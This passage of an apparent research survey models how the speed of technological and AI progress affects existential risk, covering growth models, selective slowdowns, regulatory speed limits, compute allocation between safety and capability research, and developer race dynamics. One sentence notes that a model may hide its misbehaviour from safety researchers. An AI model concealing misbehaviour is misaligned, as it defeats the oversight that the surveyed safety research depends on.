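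In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimises risk, and conclude that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so the planner faces no trade-off.

### Exceptions to the argument

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that step risk can change the answer. Suppose the hazard from developing new technology is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power $\zeta$. Since faster development also takes less time, cumulative step risk is proportional to speed raised to the power $\zeta-1$. Speed therefore makes no difference to cumulative step risk if $\zeta$ is 1, but if $\zeta$ is 2, perhaps because hurried developers make more mistakes, doubling the speed doubles it.

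In the one-year example, a $\zeta$ of 2 means that step risk halves when development takes twice as long. The cumulative hazard is then 0.072 if development takes 6 months, 0.054 for 12 months and 0.063 for 24, with a minimum at about 13 months. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in a business newsletter, quotes the general result from the December 2025 version that the safest growth rate may be finite in such cases, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Permanent stagnation is then not the safest policy, but a planner cannot tell from this result whether today's rate is too fast or too slow.

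If all the danger came from developing new technologies and none from having them, stopping altogether would be the safest choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this too, although they find that a good policy response can make faster growth safer even when $\zeta$ is above 1. Once mitigation is under way, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

$$\zeta<1+\frac{\beta}{\eta-1}.$$

With $\beta=2$ and $\eta=1.5$, the limit is 5. This generous limit depends on the assumption that one sacrifice protects against every experiment going on at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way because it covers any number of laboratories at once, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates the advantage of shared protection.

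The argument from wealth also depends on governments responding well. The paper cites work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Much of the benefit of growth in the model comes from people accepting strict rules on dangerous technology sooner, so the paper is not a case against regulation.

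### Technology has more than one dimension

The most important premise is that acceleration brings forward everything affecting the hazard by the same amount, including vaccines, treaties and safety research as well as weapons. Hardly any real decision has this effect. Speeding up AI, for example, does not automatically speed up the institutions that govern it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while protective policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable. With a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year, it can be written as

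$$\lambda(t)=0.01\,(1+t)^{k}\,(1+t)^{-2},$$

where *t* is in years, the first bracket is technology and the second is protection. If *k* is 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is only 0.02. If faster technological progress raises *k* to 1.5, it reaches 0.18 within a century and then keeps growing without limit. Acceleration has turned probable survival into certain catastrophe, because protection did not keep pace.

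*Summary* (Harris 2023), which outlines a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports another objection to the 2020 version of the model, that the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption. The current model partly answers this by letting the hazard rise with technology. But it still assumes that a rich society can keep spending to reduce the danger of what it has already invented. This is easier to believe of a risky industrial process, which a government can ban, than of instructions for making a pathogen, which it cannot take back.

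The wealth effect is also slow. The hazard in the example peaks about 25 years from now, whereas the most dangerous stage of AI development lasts only 18 months in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Growth could be much faster during that stage, but voters and governments would still have little time to spend their new wealth on safety.

### Slowing some technologies and not others

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*, means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. It changes the order in which technologies arrive and does not require a view on whether overall progress should be faster.

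In an invented example, a dangerous technology arrives in 6 years and a complete defence against it arrives in 16. In between, the hazard is 0.2 percent a year.

| Change in speed | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6 | Year 16 | 0.020 |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 3 | Year 8 | 0.010 |
| Everything at half speed | Year 12 | Year 32 | 0.040 |
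| Only the danger, three years sooner | Year 3 | Year 16 | 0.026 |
| Only the danger, three years later | Year 9 | Year 16 | 0.014 |
| Danger three years later, defence three years sooner | Year 9 | Year 13 | 0.008 |

The second and third rows are consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim that general progress shortens the dangerous period. The last row, which combines a slowdown with an acceleration, is the safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

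Delaying a single technology can also prolong exposure to other risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) considers this for superintelligent AI, which could protect humanity from most other dangers if it shared human goals. McAleese guesses that such an AI would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it were built immediately, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, McAleese puts the state risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar threats at only about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

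This conclusion is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, even though their example has a much higher background hazard, 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a one-year delay that adds 0.1 percentage points of background risk is still worthwhile if it removes one percentage point of AI risk. McAleese considers delaying AI while safety research continues, whereas a general slowdown would delay the research too.

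Step risks from other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 8 percent this century from engineered pandemics and other technological dangers, including unforeseen ones, which is close to his 10 percent for AI. If AI came first and went well, it could guard against these dangers. Suppose that delaying AI lets the technology for engineered pandemics arrive first, exposing the world to Ord's full risk of 1 in 30. A one-year delay would then remove 1 percentage point of AI risk but add up to 3.3 points of pandemic risk. A five-year delay would remove 5 points and add the same amount, so a short delay could be worse than either no delay or a long one.

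McAleese's figure of one point a year is very uncertain. It could be ten times too high without affecting the comparison with state risk, but a five-year delay in the pandemic example would then remove only half a point. Rushing AI ahead of the other technologies has a similar problem, because it leaves less time for alignment research. McAleese therefore prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies as well, but admits that coordinating this may be difficult.

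In biology, the distinction between general and selective speed matters because slowing all of science would mean losing new medicines along with new weapons. Clancy's study weighs the speed of science as a whole, but an earlier version, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), discusses whether dangerous research can be slowed separately. The mathematician John von Neumann thought it was hardly possible to ban a technology without also banning the science behind it. But he seems to have thought that selective delay for a few years was feasible, and the study points out that this could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. If AI will bring good defences against pathogens by a certain date, each year that dangerous biology is delayed means one less year of exposure.

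### Speed limits that adapt to new information

So far the planner has known how dangerous each technology is, but in practice people find out as they develop it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which a larger deployment reveals more about a technology's effects, from learning by waiting, in which information arrives as time passes. In the paper's model, learning by doing is risky because no one can scale the technology back down, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

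Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator overseeing a firm that may know more than the regulator about whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The firm agrees with society about which outcomes are better, but it may bear less of the harm or receive more of the gains, so it is more willing to take risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to take risks.

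The solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as the regulator learns. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm may expand more slowly, but if it does, it must have a reason to be cautious, and a reason that convinces a risk-taking firm would also convince society.

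Koh and Sanguanmoo prove their result without a numerical example, but an invented one can illustrate the mechanism. A technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Each year, every unit of scale brings society a benefit of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 8 if it is harmful. The firm bears only an eighth of the loss. A trial at scale 1 in the first year produces a warning 20 percent of the time. The chance that the technology is harmful is 40 percent after a warning and 2.5 percent otherwise.

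| Rule | Scale in year one | Scale in year two | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Permanent cap | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fixed timetable | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Adaptive limit | 1 | 10, or 1 after a warning | 5.8 |

The fixed timetable is worse than having no limit at all, because almost all the value of going slowly comes from being able to stop. Running a trial means giving up most of the first year's benefit, yet the timetable allows the firm to ignore the result. The firm does so because it expects to profit even after a warning.

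Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, among the rules with the best guarantee, only the adaptive limit would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later. This matters when a regulator cannot bind its successors. The result still holds if people can make a harmful technology safe over time, provided that this becomes no easier at larger scale. The rule requires the regulator to observe the scale and enforce the limit. In the model, a technology's value comes from a stream of gains and losses, so the model does not directly cover a trial that might itself end the world.

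### When a ceiling and a deadline are compatible

In Gan's model, a regulator may understand the danger reasonably well but does not know how quickly research can reduce it. The regulator promises that monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a set number of months late. The limit on delay represents the lead over a foreign rival, whose behaviour the model does not include. If research turns out to be unproductive, staying below the ceiling requires longer delays, and the regulator may be unable to keep both promises.

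In Gan's main scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, and the deadline allows a delay of 12 months.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety knowledge the last and most dangerous model needs. Without protection, that model's state hazard alone would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a minimum of 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 allowed by the deadline. Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed.

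That calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI, so meeting the minimum is not enough. Gan also tests a policy in which the company spends the first year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody yet knows whether any policy would succeed.

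At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers also get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Better evidence about productivity reduces what customers lose under the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, the company could begin with only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

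A regulator who drops the deadline can keep the ceiling for longer, but the delay may become very long. Under the rule Gan simulates, development is 12 months late at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

The assumed productivity of research is a guess. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, and treats that regime as equivalent to a one-year pause. The results also depend on whether early research still protects later models. If half the knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, learning first delivers both promised results only if research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

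Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limiting capability research to a small share of computing power, so that development takes 30 months, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the world spends longer with dangerous models. But a one-year pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because waiting with the first model is relatively safe and the computing power that builds up during the pause lets the company move through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk.

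The benefit of that early pause depends on step risk being proportional to speed. If $\zeta$ is above 1, rushing to catch up adds step risk, and the pause could do more harm than good.

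## Feedback between AI capability research and safety research

A regulator who slows AI capability research also affects safety research, because both use the same computers, staff and AI models. The static model leaves out four feedbacks between them.

- More capable AI speeds up AI research, so each advance makes the next one come sooner.
- Capability changes how productive safety work is. A stronger model can run more safety experiments, but it may also be harder to understand.
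- Safety work can advance capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.
- Companies may release safer systems sooner and to more people, which creates more opportunities for something to go wrong.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence concerns the first feedback. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent AI evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concludes that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised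 if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research, so faster progress alone is not evidence of feedback. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain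 it. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

Estimates of individual researchers' productivity support the same conclusion. In a July note, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate how much total output would rise if researchers at Anthropic produced eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of their time, output would rise by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast, though METR gives tentative reasons to doubt answers of this size. Progress may also speed up by less than researchers do, since experiments need computing power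 as well as staff.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's report to argue that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra also reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

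If the pace has doubled, a year-long safety project now has to keep up with what used to be two years of progress. The acceleration may also compound. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period.

### Evidence on the other feedbacks

Nobody has measured how much AI improves the productivity of safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that it is unclear whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams. AI can free researchers to spend more time on oversight and help them build tools that monitor other AI systems. But safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour, so safety research may be harder to speed up. People may also find AI-produced results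 harder to check.

There is also no good estimate of how much safety work advances capability. The AI Futures Project accepts that legitimate safety research can advance it, and Dean and Larsen (2026) needed a separate supplement to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to propose a boundary between capability research and other research.

The best evidence that better safety measures lead to wider deployment is a statement by Anthropic. Gan reports that in a registration statement filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026, the company describes postponing releases and restricting early access to models to give safety measures time to catch up. Better safety measures would presumably have allowed earlier or wider release. This could raise or lower risk. If a safety measure halves the danger per use and the company then doubles the number of uses, state risk does not change. But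 wider use also includes defensive uses, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

### Dividing one developer's computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan builds the first feedback into a full model and tests versions of the second and third. In the model, a single AI developer splits computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers only AI, not pathogens or nuclear weapons, so a planner cannot use its results to decide how much to spend on AI safety compared with biosecurity.

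The three shares are *x* for capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers, and they add up to 1. With the baseline values filled in, capability *F* and safety knowledge *S* grow as follows:

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\phi_0\,10^{F}\sqrt{xK},\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=\sigma\left(\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right).$$

*K* is the developer's total computing power, which doubles every six months. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts. The factor $10^F$ represents the feedback from capability to research. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at capability 1 as at capability 0. Because of the square root, halving the research share only cuts the pace to 71 percent of its previous level.

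In the baseline, development takes 18 months. Because research keeps speeding up, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 of those months and the second half only three. If AI did not speed up research, development would take about 30 months from the same starting pace.

Half of baseline safety learning needs no computing power of its own, since developers learn by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share of computing power used for safety research from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only a fifth. The constant $\sigma$, the productivity of safety research, is 0.086 a month.

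The hazard rate $\lambda$ is the one introduced earlier, in which safety knowledge scales down both state risk and step risk. It does not depend on how many customers use the AI models, so the formal model omits the feedback from safety to wider deployment.

A regulator chooses the shares over time to minimise cumulative hazard, subject to two limits. First, in the main results, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Customers value services in proportion to $\sqrt{10^{F}iK}$, discounted at 3 percent a year, so they benefit from better models as well as from more computing power. Second, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

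Gan assumes baseline shares of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also runs a milder case that starts from a 25 percent chance.

Halving the research share to 25 percent delays completion by 4.1 months, from month 18 to month 22.1. Without growth in computing power, the delay would be 7.5 months. This growth shortens the delay because the slowed developer has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

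### Who should give up computing power for safety

Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not change when each level of capability arrives. Taking it from capability research delays those levels, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous one, but it also prolongs exposure to state risk and makes customers wait longer for better models.

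The next table compares the two sources when safety already receives 14.8 percent of computing power and customers 35.2 percent. Each row moves one more percentage point to safety. Services lost are shown as a percentage of what customers would have received during the 18 months.

| Source of the extra point | Fall in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Fall in hazard per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
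| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the computing power it frees | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Taking the percentage point of computing power from capability research always lowers the hazard more here, by about 25 percent. It also delays the end of development, and how much customers lose from the delay depends on how much of the computing power freed at that point they can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95 percent, so they lose a great deal with each month of delay. They lose much less if they can never use more than 45 percent.

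Customers and capability research are equally good sources of computing power for safety when customers' share after completion is 63.5 percent. Customers are the better source when their share is higher, and capability research is better when it is lower.

The threshold depends on how the value of services rises with their quantity. If value rises with the fourth root of quantity instead of the square root, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so capability research is the better source of computing power however much of it customers could later use. If the exponent is three quarters, the threshold falls to 43 percent. The size of the sacrifice also matters, because each further unit of computing power taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once the regulator allows them to lose more than about 30 percent of services, some of the computing power should come from capability research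 even if customers could later use all of it.

The productivity of safety research matters here, as it did for pauses. If it is less than about 16 percent of the assumed level, slowing capability research lowers the hazard less than taking the same computing power from customers does.

### How far the risk falls

The following rules take all of the extra computing power from customers, stay within the 11.5 percent limit, and leave the pace of capability research unchanged.

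| Share for safety research | Chance of catastrophe, main case | Milder case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% until *F* = 0.3, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Twelve stages, from over a third down to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The best customer-funded rule found lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent in the main case and from 25 to 14 percent in the milder one, cutting cumulative hazard by about half in both. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk in the main case by at most another 0.9 percentage points at this level of lost services. The search covered only rules with a limited number of stages, so a better rule may exist.

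Both results depend on the assumed productivity of safety research. In the baseline, a one-year pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, and the best customer-funded rule leaves a risk of 51 percent. If the pause would reduce the risk only to 50 percent, the best customer-funded rule leaves a risk of 58 percent.

### What developers disclose about their computing power

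The assumed shares can be compared with the published figures below, which Gan collected from company accounts and outside estimates. Most of these figures measure spending rather than computing power.

| Developer and period | What the figure covers | Share of spending on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research and development | About 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research and development | About 50% |
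| Anthropic, 2025 | Research and development | About 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Everything except paying customers | At least 62% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Everything except paying customers | At least 73% |

The assumed 50 percent for capability research is at the low end of these figures, though they also include some safety work, and the last two include free users and internal use. In the model, once capability research's share exceeds 64 percent, it becomes the better source of computing power for safety however much customers can use, because losing one more percentage point barely slows research that has so much. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that extra computing power for safety should come from capability research. This could be wrong if free users and internal use make up enough of the 73 percent.

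Figures for safety research are much scarcer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that between 13 and 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research computing power and AI-led research used about 12 percent.

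The 6 percent is a share of research computing power, whereas the model's 5 percent is a share of total computing power. If research uses 50 to 73 percent of the total, safety gets about 3 to 4.4 percent, slightly less than the model assumes. The estimate covers one week and relies on approximate labels.

To get better data, Dean and Larsen propose that each company log all its computing work, including who ran it, on which chips and for what purpose, and publish the totals. In their illustrative example, slowing frontier AI development means cutting capability research from 66 to 20 percent of computing power, with 51 percent going to customers. They argue that companies would have strong reasons to cheat, so the basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

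### Why safety work comes early

In the best twelve-stage rule, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and falls to its minimum of 5 percent once capability is halfway to its final level. Reaching that point takes about 15 months, which is most of the calendar time, so "early" here refers to capability rather than time. The two-stage rule also keeps its higher safety share for about a year.

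If safety research and customers both receive more than their minimum, the best ratio of their shares changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{s}{i}=2\,\frac{d\log\sigma}{dt}-2\,\frac{\lambda}{A}-G+2r-\mu\frac{dF}{dt}.$$

*A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, which is the shadow price of safety knowledge and shrinks as the danger passes. *G* is the growth rate of computing power. As total computing power grows, moving a percentage point of it from customers to safety deprives customers of more services but produces no more learning than before, which favours earlier safety work. The last term also favours earlier safety work, because better models make customers' computing power more valuable. Only the discount rate, *r*, and rising safety productivity favour later safety work. If safety productivity is constant, the ratio falls by at least 10 percent a month in the baseline.

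This result depends heavily on the baseline assumption that stronger AI makes capability research up to ten times as fast but does not make safety research more productive. If it helps safety research too, there is a reason to wait. For the ratio to rise at any point, safety productivity has to grow more than 3.2-fold over the period, though that alone is not sufficient. On the full-speed path, the formula requires about a sixteenfold increase. A tenfold increase, matching the one for capability research, would therefore weaken the case for early safety work without reversing it.

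Other changes could also favour waiting. If safety learning depends on the amount of computing power it uses and not just its share, growth in computing power can stop favouring early work. If knowledge about weak models becomes useless for stronger ones, early research protects against less of the later danger. Gan finds that the ratio could rise in a case where productivity triples and early knowledge loses half of its protective effect by the end. The result could also reverse if people value extra services less as they become richer, as many growth models assume.

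### When safety work also advances capability

Gan models this feedback by assuming that each unit of computing power spent on safety also provides a fifth of a unit of capability research. Gan therefore replaces *x* with $x+0.2s$ in the capability equation and adjusts the equation so that development with the original shares still takes 18 months.

Suppose a regulator sets safety at 14.5 percent without knowing about this spillover, and customers can later use all the computing power that development frees. Capability research then speeds up by about 2 percent, and development ends about six days earlier. The chance of catastrophe rises from 58.1 to 58.7 percent because safety knowledge has less time to accumulate.

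A regulator who knew about the spillover could do much better. Faster development also gives customers better models sooner, so they lose fewer services than the limit allows. The regulator could use the difference to fund more safety research, which would lower the risk to about 53 percent. Spillover can therefore make safety research more worthwhile, even though it brings dangerous capabilities sooner.

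In this exercise, knowing about spillover reduces risk more than knowing how productive safety research is. Among fixed rules with the same limit on lost services, not knowing productivity raises risk by at most 0.15 percentage points in the cases without spillover, because about the same division is best in all of them. Not knowing about spillover raises risk by up to 5.9 points, because spillover changes how much safety research the regulator can choose within that limit.

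If safety research also advances capability, a company has a reason to describe profitable research as safety work, which the comparison leaves out. A minimum safety share will then slow development less than it seems to.

### When AI speeds up another technology

These feedbacks can also affect other technologies. AI can speed up both the design of dangerous pathogens and the development of defences against them. Chan and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether defensive uses arrive before harmful ones spread, and that institutions may not speed up along with AI.

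A simple invented model shows why. Suppose AI progress doubles the danger from attackers *g* times a year and also halves it *g* times a year through better defences. Attackers start using each new AI capability after *m* years, and defenders after *L* years. At time *t*, attackers have multiplied the danger by $2^{g(t-m)}$ and defenders have divided it by $2^{g(t-L)}$, so the hazard rate from pathogens is

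$$\lambda_P=\lambda_0\,2^{\,g(L-m)}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the hazard when both sides have equally recent AI. If it is 0.1 percent a year, the results are as follows.

| Position of defenders | One doubling a year | Two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years behind attackers | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Level with attackers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One year ahead of attackers | 0.05% | 0.025% |

AI helps attackers and defenders equally in this example, but doubling the pace of AI progress quadruples the hazard rate if defenders are two years behind. They may well be, because a new vaccine needs trials and factories, while an attacker needs no one's approval. Any given amount of AI progress then takes half as long, so the cumulative hazard doubles. If faster progress also halved both delays, the hazard rate would stay the same and the cumulative hazard would fall by half, in line with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's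 argument for faster progress in general.

The balance is worse if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose AI doubles the hazard every year but improves defences enough to halve the hazard only every two years. The net effect is that the hazard doubles every two years, and a shorter delay for defenders only postpones the problem.

An estimate of pathogen exposure therefore depends on an assumption about AI progress, and changing that assumption can substantially change the best division of a budget. In the earlier example with 20 units of effort, the exposures were 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for pathogens and 1 percent for nuclear weapons, and the best division was 16 units for AI and 4 for pathogens. Suppose the 3 percent estimate was based on one doubling a year, with defenders two years behind. With two doublings a year, the pathogen exposure becomes 11.5 percent. If nothing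 else changes, the best division is then 9.3 units for AI and 10.7 for pathogens, which leaves a total exposure of 8.9 percent, compared with 10.7 percent under the old division.

Faster AI progress also changes which work is most valuable. At one doubling a year, bringing defences into use a year sooner halves the hazard, while at two doublings it cuts the hazard by three quarters. Vaccine factories could save that year, and so could safety research that lets defenders trust a new AI system sooner. Safeguards that keep the system from attackers for an extra year would have the same effect. Releasing the system to everyone at once could shorten the delay for both defenders and attackers, and would raise the hazard if it shortened the attackers' delay more.

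## What changes when competing developers choose their own mitigation

A planner puts each unit of effort where it removes the most risk. Competing AI developers decide separately how much to spend on safety, and each compares the cost with the benefit to itself. They tend to spend too little because others share the benefit and because resources spent on safety cannot be used to get ahead.

### Free-riding on other developers' safety work

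Suppose *n* equal developers share a single risk. The exposure is $R=r\,e^{-0.1E}$, where *E* is their combined effort. A catastrophe would cost each developer *D*, and each unit of effort costs *c* to the developer that makes it. Developer *i* therefore minimises

$$D\,r\,e^{-0.1E}+c\,e_i$$

and stops when another unit would save it no more than *c*, which happens at $R=10c/D$. Developers who chose together would count the harm to all *n* of them and stop at $R=10c/(nD)$. Separate choices therefore leave *n* times as much risk. Dividing the exposure by *n* takes $\ln(n)/0.1$ units, so total effort falls short by 6.9 units for two developers, 11.0 for three and 23.0 for ten.

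Suppose exposure is 10 percent with no effort, and each developer adds a unit of effort only if it removes at least 0.4 percentage points. Each unit removes about a tenth of the remaining exposure, so developers choosing separately stop at 4 percent, after 9.2 units in total. Two developers choosing together would accept a reduction of 0.2 points per unit, because both benefit, and would continue to 2 percent, which takes 16.1 units in total.

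If the developers have unequal stakes, the one with the most to lose does all the mitigation. A developer that would stop reducing risk at 3 percent makes all 12.0 units of effort needed to reach that level, and a rival that would stop at 4 percent makes none.

Even if the two developers choose their mitigation jointly, they do too little when outsiders bear most of the harm. If the developers together suffer a tenth of the total harm, their preferred exposure of 2 percent is ten times what society would choose.

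### Races in which caution costs speed

Free-riding would occur even if safety work never slowed anyone down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which safety work does slow teams down. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *M* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-z$, where *z* measures enmity between teams.

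Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety slightly, by $\epsilon$, a team raises its chance of winning by $\epsilon/M$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *zs*. The cut also adds $\epsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s=\frac{M}{zn},$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger *M* raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

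The next table uses the paper's formulas with *M* = 2, so the largest possible difference in capability between teams is twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
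| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The entries are probabilities of disaster. Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks too. In this model, disaster is never more likely when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, but full information can be safer than private information. With two teams, *M* = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 percent if everyone's capability is public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own.

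Adding rivals can also occasionally lower the risk. With *M* = 5, enmity of 0.5 and private information, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In the model, teams choose their safety level only once, with no budget and no passage of time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a budget. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

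When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. An invented example shows why this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 10, and is otherwise worth 1 to the winner. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2. But a firm that drops out while a rival succeeds expects −2.0, so it would rather win than drop out, though it would prefer that no firm raced. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development.

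The critical number of firms also determines whether giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A funder who gives computing power to AI companies therefore needs to know how competitive the industry is.

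### When competitors can respond to each other

In a race that lasts years, a developer can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster, with hazard rate $\lambda$, that would end their profits. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at rate $\beta$.

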